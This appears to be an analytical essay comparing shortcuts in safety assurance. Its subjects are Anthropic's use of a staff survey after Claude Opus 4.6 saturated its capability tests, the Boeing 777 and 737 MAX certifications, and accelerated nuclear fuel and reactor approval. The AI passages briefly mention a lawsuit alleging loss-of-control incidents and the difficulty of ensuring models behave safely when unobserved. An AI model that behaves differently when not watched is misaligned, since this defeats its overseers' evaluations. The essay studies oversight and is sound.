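More testing time does not always help, because a model can score too high for the tests to measure its ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported in the accompanying system card that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. The scores were so high that the tests could no longer rule out the level of ability that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher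 within three months.

A survey is quick, and people who use a model every day may know things that a test cannot measure. But 16 answers is a small sample, and even if it were random, up to about 17% of similar employees could disagree, at 95% confidence. More importantly, this figure describes the employees' opinions, not the model's ability. They work for the same company and use similar tools, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

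OpenAI's testers raised a concern about GPT-4o that the automated tests had missed. At Anthropic, staff opinion instead supported the conclusion that a model was below a danger threshold. This use is riskier because mistaken reassurance can end testing too early, while a mistaken warning usually only leads to some extra testing. Anthropic could make its staff surveys more informative by asking employees for predictions it can check, such as which week-long tasks the model will complete without help. After a few models, it would know how far to trust their predictions.

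### The critics and the companies' answers

OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Its chief executive, Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

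One measure OpenAI suggests is how well a model predicts text. The company has published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them, and its chief scientist admits that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Anthropic has delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and says it made this decision independently of any security incident.

In a lawsuit filed in November, the state of California alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and describes the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

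Some of the disagreement is about what developers can learn only by releasing a model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, regrets having promoted "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from their use. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but he objects to releasing models with known flaws when the only benefit is an earlier release. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that the practice had been a huge success, and that if further scaling is now too dangerous, the industry will have learned this from releasing models in steps. The GPT-4o episode supports both views, because public use exposed the flaw within days, but some testers had already seen a warning sign before the launch.

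David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay quoted in thezvi, he argues that new rules will not be enough without a stronger safety culture, and that AI companies need slow, careful planning and several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He also thinks that ensuring more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching will require new science, which more testing time alone would not provide.

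Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct", and agreed that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Robinson thinks AI companies should become more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague who, as far as he knows, had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Mowshowitz thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for superintelligence.

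## Two faster routes to aircraft certification: the Boeing 777 and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators sometimes let manufacturers take a shorter route to approval, and the results were very different for two Boeing aircraft. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the 777 to fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport as soon as it entered service. Earlier twin-engine aircraft had needed long airline experience first. In 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a new version of a 1960s design, so Boeing did not have to reassess the whole aircraft. The 777 made a million flights under the long-distance rules without a crash. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

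### Matching scrutiny to consequences

To certify an aircraft, engineers classify each possible failure by its worst effect, and the class sets how unlikely the failure has to be. No practical test can show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so for software the class instead determines how thoroughly developers have to specify, test and review the code. DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, has five levels, each with its own number of objectives.

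| Hazard class | Typical worst effect | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much higher workload for the crew, possibly injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
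| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

Suppose a program lowers the aircraft's nose if the aircraft is slow and its flaps are up. At level C, testers must run every statement at least once, so a single test with a slow aircraft and raised flaps is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the program does not lower the nose. Level A requires evidence that speed and flap position can each change the outcome on their own, which takes three tests.

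It makes sense to spend less effort on a reading light than on the flight controls. But if engineers put a failure in too low a class, the probability target, the testing and the independent review all weaken at once. The system can then meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

### The experience that the 777 skipped

US rules kept two-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an adequate airport unless the FAA authorised more. From 1985 the FAA authorised longer flying times under its ETOPS (extended operations) scheme. Approval to fly up to 120 minutes away normally required 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world's fleet. Approval for 180 minutes normally required at least another year of reliable 120-minute operations.

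The limit for 180-minute flights was 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. We can estimate what that means for an aircraft three hours from an airport. The chance per hour that either engine stops is 2 × 0.00002, and the chance that the other stops during the three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002. The chance of losing both is therefore:

(2 × 0.00002) × (3 × 0.00002) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹

That is 2.4 in a billion per hour of flight, close to the target for catastrophic failures. But the calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, so it leaves out any single cause that could stop both, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines.

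Boeing did not want its customers to wait for the 777 to gain this experience. Rival aircraft with three or four engines could cross oceans immediately, and few airlines would buy a long-range aircraft they could not fully use for two years or more. Boeing therefore asked the FAA to approve the 777 from the start for flights up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, a process known as early ETOPS.

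### Five kinds of compensating evidence

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what Boeing had to provide instead:

1. **Design for reliability.** Earlier rules required an aircraft to land safely after an engine shutdown. Boeing also had to design the 777's engine systems to prevent shutdowns.
2. **Lessons from earlier aircraft.** Boeing had to list the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on its previous aircraft and show how the new design avoided them.
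3. **Tests.** One engine of each type had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground. A complete aircraft with each engine type then had to make 1,000 flights that imitated airline service, at least 500 of them with a heavily used engine.
4. **Demonstrated reliability.** Failures during the test flights had to be similar in type and frequency to those on aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.
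5. **Problem tracking.** Boeing had to fix every relevant problem before approval, and keep reporting new ones for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service.

A board drawn from several FAA offices reviewed the evidence. If a serious problem required a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or allow only shorter diversions. It accepted that none of the five elements was enough alone, but judged them together "an acceptable substitute" for airline experience.

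This route was faster for the airlines but meant more work for Boeing and the FAA. It added nine months to certification, and FAA staff spent 120,000 hours on the aircraft, about three times as many as on any other. *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (The Seattle Times, 1993) reported that Boeing replied to critics that year by promising more than 70 new engine tests and more than 140 new tests of other systems.

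### The statistical objection

Some pilots were sceptical. One from Air Canada asked whether anyone wanted to take a new aircraft to its limits while the paint was still wet. Two of the seven parties who commented on the FAA's proposal opposed 180-minute approval without airline service. One suggested requiring 20,000 engine-hours for engines derived from an older design and 50,000 for those using new technology.

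Another commenter objected that a test programme could not demonstrate such low failure rates with enough confidence. By the rule of three, showing that the shutdown rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours requires 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. A two-engine aircraft making 1,000 flights, most of them under two hours, accumulates only a few thousand. The FAA agreed that the tests could not support a statistical estimate and left the numerical limit out of the 777's conditions.

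The full method was not conclusive either. An engine type with five shutdowns in 250,000 hours has an observed rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, exactly the limit, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate is 0.042, about twice the limit. That bound is still far tighter than the test flights could give.

The FAA relied instead on records of past failures. On aircraft approved under the earlier rules, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had occurred within 3,000 flights. The FAA concluded that the tests would reveal "virtually all potential causes" of shutdowns. But those records came from whole fleets, while the ground test used one engine of each type. Suppose a fault stops one engine in 50 during its first 3,000 flights. The fault would probably appear several times in a fleet with 200 engines, but there would be only a 2% chance of it stopping a single test engine. Inspectors can improve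 the odds of finding it by taking the test engine apart afterwards and looking for parts that are beginning to fail.

The FAA also cited the Airbus A320, whose engine shutdown rate was seven times the 180-minute limit four months after it entered service and took 16 months to fall within the limit. The FAA noted that the engines had shut down only twice in two years, and that the first shutdown produced a high rate because the fleet had flown so few hours. That is a fair point, but two shutdowns are also too few to show that the engines had been reliable from the start.

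European regulators were more cautious and initially allowed only 120 minutes. Before allowing 180 minutes, they required 20,000 hours of service for two of the engine types and 50,000 for General Electric's new design. United Airlines, the first customer, also kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to reassure its pilots.

### What the tests had missed

None of the three engine types had an in-flight shutdown in at least its first year of service. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), which proposed changes to the test requirements, the highest 12-month shutdown rates were 0.018 per 1,000 hours for Pratt & Whitney's engine, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce's and 0.021 for General Electric's. The FAA describes all three as within the limit, although General Electric's was slightly above it for one month.

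But significant design problems appeared in every engine type after approval, and for two years the FAA was concerned that early ETOPS might have failed. Some of these problems could have stopped an engine in other circumstances. Boeing, the engine makers and regulators dealt with them as reports arrived, so the fifth element made up for some of what the tests had missed.

After the 3,000-flight tests, the manufacturers took the engines apart and recorded the condition of the parts. Some of the conditions they recorded later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. The inspectors had classed these as minor deviations, and nobody had been required to work out how they might develop. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early failures. More test flights might have added little, because the tests had already produced the evidence and people had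 misjudged it.

In October 2003 the FAA began requiring a complete inspection of the test engine and an analysis of anything abnormal (Federal Register, 2003). It also stopped requiring exactly 1,000 flights. Only 91 of those flights had lasted two hours or more, although the approval was for long flights. The new test concentrated on long flights and diversions, during which, for example, water trapped in the engine might freeze.

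The 737 Next Generation, another Boeing aircraft, provides the best evidence about the limits of failure-free tests. It went through much of the 777 programme, including the 3,000-flight engine test, but not the 1,000 flights. The FAA agreed to consider it for 120-minute flights after 15,000 engine-hours of service instead of the usual 250,000. In April 1998 the fleet passed 15,000 hours without a shutdown. Between May and July, six engines shut down from three different causes, and the shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the 0.05 limit for 120-minute flights.

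The clean start had been weak evidence. An engine type with a true rate of 0.085 has a 28% chance of running for 15,000 hours without a shutdown:

e^(−0.085 × 15) ≈ 0.28

The FAA waited until the problems were under control, and approved the aircraft after more than 300,000 engine-hours. It concluded that many failures in testing suggest a design is not ready, but that a small number of failures does not show it is ready. It also changed its explanation of why early ETOPS works. In 1994 it had expected the five elements to make aircraft as reliable as those with airline experience. By 2003 it said that the design and test requirements did not ensure that level of reliability, but made the aircraft reliable enough for people to manage the remaining problems in service.

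That management was easier for the 777 because its fleet grew slowly. The 737 fleet flew so many hours so quickly that new problems appeared faster than Boeing and the engine maker could fix the known ones.

By May 2007, the 777 had made a million ETOPS flights, according to Boeing (2007), and no 777 had been lost in a crash. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is about three per million ETOPS flights.

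The first 777 crash happened in January 2008, when neither engine responded to the crew's demand for more thrust on approach to Heathrow after a long, cold flight from Beijing. Everyone survived. British investigators found that ice had restricted the fuel flow to both engines. The certification rules did not cover this risk because nobody had recognised it. The extra years of airline service that Boeing avoided would probably not have revealed it, since the fleet had been flying for more than 12 years before the crash.

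Lessons from earlier aircraft are also less useful for new technology, as one commenter warned the FAA in the 1990s. Boeing's later 787 used a large lithium-ion battery, which the company estimated would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Batteries gave off smoke twice in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and regulators grounded the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX as a new version of an old aircraft

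Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to reassess the changed parts and anything they affect, but not the rest. The MAX was the 12th version derived from the original 737, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Some of the design rules it had to meet dated from 1967.

After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to review how it had approved the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. But it found that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond.

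An engineer could review the 737 MAX's engines, software, sensors and cockpit warnings separately without seeing the danger of the combination. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, it triggered both MCAS and cockpit warnings, and the warnings made it harder for pilots to understand what MCAS was doing.

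### MCAS grows, but its hazard class does not

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees, and acted only when the angle of attack and the force of the turn were both high enough. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. The limit rose to about 2.5 degrees, and at low speed the angle of attack alone could trigger MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the angle sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS could act again.

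The Joint Authorities Technical Review asks whether poor communication was one reason nobody dealt with the possible consequences of changing MCAS from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one. The review found that Boeing's submissions to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

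Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. If it had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing based the lower classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds.

Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), it simulated only the movement of the tail and not the warnings that a failed sensor would also set off. The test was therefore a poor proxy for the real failure. In another simulator session, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. In its final report, the House committee criticised the assumptions about pilots' response times,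 according to Business Jet Traveler.

### Training and delegated reviews

Pilots were the main protection against an MCAS failure, but most did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, which takes time and costs airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who decided on training did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

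Boeing argued that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because its failure would resemble a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had already trained for. But the two looked different in the cockpit. A runaway stabiliser typically moves continuously, while MCAS stopped when the pilots corrected it and started again seconds later.

The FAA's own review was another possible check. The FAA has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of its compliance checks. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA does not have enough specialists to examine everything itself. But they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. AIN's *Review panel faults FAA Boeing Max certification report* (2019) says the joint review found signs of "undue pressures" on these employees at Boeing, and concluded that the FAA's limited involvement and poor knowledge of MCAS had left it unable to assess Boeing's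 work properly. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* reports that the review also found the FAA had assigned too few specialists.

These decisions reinforced one another. The hazard class depended on how pilots would respond, their training depended on an outdated description of MCAS, and the FAA decided how closely to look based on what Boeing had told it. Someone reassessing the whole aircraft after MCAS changed could have noticed all three problems.

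### The crashes and the warning between them

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia with 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, and that MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The same aircraft had the same failure the day before, but that day's crew regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail. The investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's coordination, so MCAS was not the only cause.

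Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the failure. In an internal analysis, the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the motor, as the procedure directed, but at that speed they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but argued that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's performance. Both views are compatible with the main criticism of the certification, that it relied too heavily on pilots responding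 correctly.

### How Boeing and the FAA explained it

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's majority staff, blames both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), lists the causes as faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

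Boeing initially said that it had followed its usual design and certification process, and that its assumptions about pilots were standard in the industry. The joint review partly supports this, since it recommends re-examining those standards for modern aircraft. Boeing later acknowledged mistakes, and in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told the Senate in 2020 that both Boeing and the FAA had made mistakes, and that people had not understood the full effect of the design changes.

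A committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft, rather than by the shorter route, would not necessarily have made it safer. The second conclusion is plausible, because a new certificate would not by itself have corrected the assumption about pilots. But it would have required Boeing to meet more of the current rules, including those on cockpit warnings.

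The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and acts only once for each event, and pilots train for its failure in a simulator. The FAA also had independent experts evaluate the redesign, as described in its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Boeing thus did much of the work it had tried to avoid, in addition to the redesign.

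### The 2020 law and slower certification

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and about important changes to those systems. The FAA has to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and must review safety-critical features and assumptions about pilots before delegating certain decisions. The law also protects employees who report safety problems.

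Certification has since taken much longer. Boeing applied to certify the first MAX in June 2012 and received approval in March 2017, less than five years later. The smaller MAX 7 first flew in 2018 and the larger MAX 10 in 2021, but neither had received approval by the end of 2025. The 777X, a new version of the 777, first flew in January 2020, and Boeing now expects to deliver it in 2027.

It is hard to say how much of this delay comes from the law, because the pandemic, technical faults and a door panel that blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024 also slowed the work. Some of the delay was useful, because Boeing had to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and damage the engine's housing. In 2022 Congress made an exception to the law, letting the MAX 7 and MAX 10 keep an older warning system on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet.

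### Why one shortcut worked better

Boeing and the FAA knew exactly which requirement the 777 would not have to meet. The FAA published that requirement and the proposed substitutes, answered objections in public, and gave a board of its own specialists the power to recommend a delay. When the substitutes proved weaker than expected, the reporting system revealed the problems and the FAA changed the tests.

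On the MAX, each saving was justified separately, and nobody had to assess their combined effect. Pilots were supposed to compensate for MCAS's reliance on one sensor, but Boeing had also reduced what they would be taught. Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. Boeing employees also did delegated work on the 777, so delegation alone cannot explain the difference between the two programs. The FAA had made early ETOPS a special project on the 777, but it paid little attention to MCAS on the MAX because it had not understood how much the system had changed.

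Two aircraft are too few to prove a general claim, and the 737 Next Generation shows that early ETOPS could have looked worse on another aircraft. The current regulation is also cautious. The FAA's *Appendix K* still requires 250,000 engine-hours when a manufacturer relies on service experience. The FAA may accept fewer if there is compensating evidence, including experience with another aircraft, but a significant part of the experience must come from the new aircraft.

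### Certifying software that nobody wrote line by line

Machine learning creates a new version of this problem. Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace each piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests exercise all of it. In a neural network, a single image may exercise every line of code, because the program performs the same multiplications for every input. The network's behavior depends on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace each one to a requirement.

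In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation. It focuses on systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones. EASA's approach replaces some of the usual software evidence with "learning assurance". Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on held-out data. They must also show that small disturbances do not cause large errors, and monitor the system in use.

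This evidence is open to the same statistical objection as the early ETOPS tests. One answer is to give the most critical role to a simple conventional program, which can check the network's output and take over when that output is unsafe. Most of the assurance then depends on the simple program. But if the program and the network rely on the same sensor, a false reading could make both fail, much as a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS.

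The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also favours gradual steps, starting with less critical uses. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. Developers can test a fixed system in the version that will fly. If a system keeps learning, the evidence gathered before approval may no longer apply after the next update, and the FAA expects such systems to need a different method of assurance.

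## Faster nuclear fuel qualification and faster reactor licensing

Some faults in reactor fuel, like some in the 777's engines, appear only after years of use. Developing and testing a new fuel has traditionally taken about 20 years. American laboratories and companies are trying to cut this to as little as five, partly by making the fuel age faster. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, to decide on applications for new ones within 18 months. He also set the Department of Energy the goal of starting three experimental reactors by 4 July 2026, without NRC licences.

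### Why a new fuel takes 20 years

To qualify a fuel, the developer must show that fuel made to a fixed specification behaves as assumed in the reactor's safety case. Most fuel consists of pellets or metal rods inside a sealed metal tube called the cladding. When uranium atoms split, they produce other elements, including gases such as xenon. These make the fuel swell and raise the pressure in the tube, while neutrons gradually damage the cladding. If the cladding breaks, radioactive material escapes into the coolant.

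The full method, which Crawford and colleagues described in 2007, has roughly four phases:

1. Choose a fuel material and a cladding.
2. Irradiate samples in a test reactor to find out whether the idea works.
3. Improve the design and test it under the conditions it will meet, including accidents.
4. Make the fuel to its final specification and demonstrate it at full scale.

Irradiation is slow because burnup, the share of the fuel's heavy atoms that have split, builds up only as fast as the fuel produces energy. At normal power, a test to high burnup can last up to 12 years. Researchers learn what to change only after they cut the fuel open in a hot cell, a shielded room with remote-controlled tools, so two tests in a row can take up to 24 years.

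### Models and small tests first

*Accelerating nuclear fuel development and qualification* (Terrani et al., 2020) proposed using computer models from the start to decide which fuel properties most need testing. Companies and national laboratories in the Accelerated Fuel Qualification Working Group developed the idea in their *Accelerated Fuel Qualification White Paper* (2021).

Under this method, engineers list the ways the fuel could fail, then rank the processes behind each failure by how much they matter and how well they are understood. They test the important but poorly understood processes one at a time while building models of them. They test complete fuel pins last, and need fewer of them because these tests mainly check the model's predictions. This merges phases 2 and 3 of the full method but keeps the full-scale demonstration.

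The saving in measurements depends on the model. If engineers know from physics what shape a curve has, a few measurements are enough to fix its position, but so few may not reveal the mistake if they have the shape wrong.

One of the group's examples is uranium dioxide with a little chromium oxide added. Researchers simulated individual atoms to work out how quickly xenon moves through the fuel, then used the result in a program that simulates whole fuel rods. The group reports that the predictions compared well with the gas released by two rods in Norway's Halden test reactor. This is encouraging, but uranium dioxide is the fuel engineers know best. The method would save the most time on unfamiliar fuels, where the models are based on much less data.

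Oak Ridge National Laboratory tests individual processes on fuel samples smaller than 4 cubic millimetres. Most of the heat in such a small sample comes from gamma rays that the surrounding metal absorbs, not from fission, so researchers can speed up fission without overheating the fuel. But the samples have no cladding to press against, so complete fuel pins still need testing.

### The physics of a thinner pin

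Idaho National Laboratory speeds up the irradiation of complete pins by making them thinner. It calls this the Fission Accelerated Steady-state Test (FAST). Consider a long cylinder of fuel with radius r and heat conductivity k, which produces heat q in each unit of volume. In a steady state, all the heat produced within a distance x of the centre has to flow out through the surface at x. For a piece of length L:

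q × πx²L = k × 2πxL × (temperature gradient at x)

temperature gradient at x = qx/2k

Adding up this gradient from the centre to the surface gives the temperature difference between them:

ΔT = qr²/4k

Halving the radius cuts r² to a quarter, so the fuel can produce four times as much heat per unit of volume without getting any hotter in the middle. Because the heat comes from splitting atoms, burnup also rises four times as fast. The table shows this calculation for fuel that produces 20 kilowatts per metre of length and has a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree.

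| | Full size | Half the radius | A third of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 4 mm | 2 mm | 1.33 mm |
| Heat per unit of volume | 1× | 4× | 9× |
| Temperature rise from surface to centre | 531 °C | 531 °C | 531 °C |
| Temperature gradient at the surface | 265 °C per mm | 531 °C per mm | 796 °C per mm |
| Time to the same burnup | 12 years | 3 years | 1.3 years |

The last row agrees with the Working Group's estimates of two to three years for half the diameter and one to two years for one-third the diameter.

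The thinner pin has twice the temperature gradient of a full-size pin, because the temperature falls by the same amount over half the distance. The Working Group writes that few fuel behaviours depend strongly on the gradient, but that researchers have to allow for it when they interpret a test.

Slow processes also have only a quarter of the usual time. The distance that gas atoms wander grows with the square root of time, so they get half as far. Because the pin is thinner, that is the same fraction of its width as usual. But the gas first has to escape from the small crystals, or grains, that make up the fuel, and these are no smaller than before.

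Fission complicates this further because it jostles the atoms and can make them move faster. If the gas moved four times as fast under four times the fission rate, it would still cover the full distance. Some processes therefore depend on the number of fissions and others only on time, so no single speed-up works for both. *Behavior of inert fission gas under accelerated irradiation* warns that burnup may no longer be enough to interpret an accelerated test, and that researchers may also have to account for the fission rate.

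FAST speeds up burnup but not the neutron dose to the cladding, which creates another mismatch. If the dose builds up at its normal rate, the cladding of a half-width pin will have received only a quarter of the usual dose when the fuel reaches full burnup. The test could then miss a failure in which swollen fuel cracks cladding that years of neutron exposure have made brittle.

### Results from Idaho and Oak Ridge

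Idaho National Laboratory started the FAST programme in 2018 and put the first pins into its Advanced Test Reactor in 2020. Beausoleil's *Fission Accelerated Steady-state Testing (FAST)* describes a plan to irradiate 50 specimens to as much as 5% burnup in a single operating cycle. The first pins came out after one cycle, but the next stage was delayed for several years while the laboratory modified its hot-cell equipment.

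*Examination of FAST-1 Accelerated Fission Rate Metallic Fuel Test*, by Beausoleil and Capriotti, reports that much of what researchers saw when they cut the pins open contradicted expectations of conventional fuel behaviour. The acceleration may have changed how the fuel behaves, which would make the test a poor proxy for normal use. Alternatively, the test may have worked as intended and shown that the conventional expectations are wrong for these designs.

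Idaho included control pins that can help separate these explanations. Beausoleil, Yao and colleagues, in *Irradiation Testing of U-Zr Fuels*, describe pins based on designs irradiated at normal speed decades ago in two American fast reactors, EBR-II and FFTF. If a thin copy irradiated at high speed swells and releases gas as the original did, the acceleration probably distorted the results little. Otherwise, the difference between the two gives an estimate of the error. Patnaik, Beausoleil and Capriotti (2024), in *Fission accelerated steady-state post irradiation examinations*, measured the quantities needed for such a comparison, including changes in the pins' diameter and the amount of gas released.

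This is close to a direct test of the shortcut against the full method. It would be more convincing if the researchers fixed a non-inferiority margin beforehand. A match would apply mainly to the alloys in the control pins, because a new fuel may respond differently to a higher fission rate. In the meantime, researchers can use FAST to compare new designs with the controls under the same accelerated conditions, since errors that affect both equally will not change which one looks better.

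Oak Ridge researchers are also cautious, writing in *Role of Accelerated Burnup Irradiation Testing in Support of Accelerated Fuel Qualification* (2025) that engineers have known about accelerated burnup for decades but have not worked out exactly how to use it to qualify a fuel. Their priority is to understand how the fission rate affects diffusion and the fuel's internal structure. The five-year goal may also be optimistic, since *Integrating Advanced Modeling and Accelerated Testing for a Modernized Fuel Qualification Paradigm* estimates that the first stages alone will take five to seven years.

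The NRC has shown interest in models that would reduce the test data a new fuel needs, according to White, Nelson and Andersson in *Accelerating Nuclear Fuel Qualification through Multiscale Models*. But in January 2026, more than four years after the white paper, Faibish and Stanek still only hoped, in *Special Issue on Accelerated Fuel Qualification*, that NRC staff would "recognize the methodology". The Working Group expected licensing to proceed much as before, with a validated model and a near full-scale demonstration as evidence, and had not asked for an easier review.

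### Five reactors that started without an NRC licence

Trump's orders of May 2025 changed the review itself. That August, the Department of Energy chose 11 projects from ten companies for its Reactor Pilot Program. The companies pay for their own reactors, and the department authorises the tests instead of the NRC. The table lists the reactors that, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), had reached criticality by 22 November 2026 under this programme or its successor, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Criticality is the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, because each generation of neutrons causes as many fissions as the one before.

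| Reactor | First critical in 2026 | Site | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear, Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | 18 June | Utah | Pilot |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Launch Pad |
| Aalo Atomics, test reactor | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |
| Oklo, Groves-1 | 5 August | Texas | Pilot |

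Los Alamos National Laboratory and Westinghouse also each started a small experimental reactor at a research centre in Nevada, bringing the total for the year to seven.

The department says it beat its target, with four reactors critical by the deadline. But the target was three reactors running outside the national laboratories, and three of the four were on Idaho National Laboratory's site, so on a strict reading only Valar's reactor counted by 4 July. All four could count on a more generous reading, because private companies built them and the laboratories were only hosts.

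The four reactors reached the target at zero power, producing almost no heat. Valar said that "criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering", as quoted in POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). A zero-power test shows whether the core behaves as calculated, but reveals little about overheating after the chain reaction stops, a major danger in a reactor accident. Just after the reaction stops, radioactive fission products still release about 6% of the reactor's earlier power. Ward 250's initial test power is 100 kilowatts of heat, which would leave about 6 kilowatts. Valar wants to scale the design up to 5 megawatts of electricity, which would take roughly 15 megawatts of heat and leave about 900 kilowatts for the cooling system to remove.

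Some of the companies have gone further. *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026) reports that Valar began to raise Ward 250's power on 23 June and used the reactor to run a computer chip on 1 July. In November, Oklo announced that the department had cleared Groves-1 for unrestricted operation. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a successor, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

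Even years of operation would not demonstrate safety statistically. A common target for today's large reactors is less than one severe core damage event in 10,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 reactor-years without such damage, and five reactors running for ten years provide only 50. Regulators have always had to rely on analysis and on tests of individual parts, so assurance depends heavily on how well somebody checks the analysis.

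### Which reviews became shorter

For the test reactors, the Department of Energy replaced the NRC licence with five steps of its own: a partnership agreement, an agreement on the safety design, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis, and a readiness review before start-up. The department approved Valar's preliminary analysis in February 2026 and the final one on 23 April, eight weeks before the reactor went critical.

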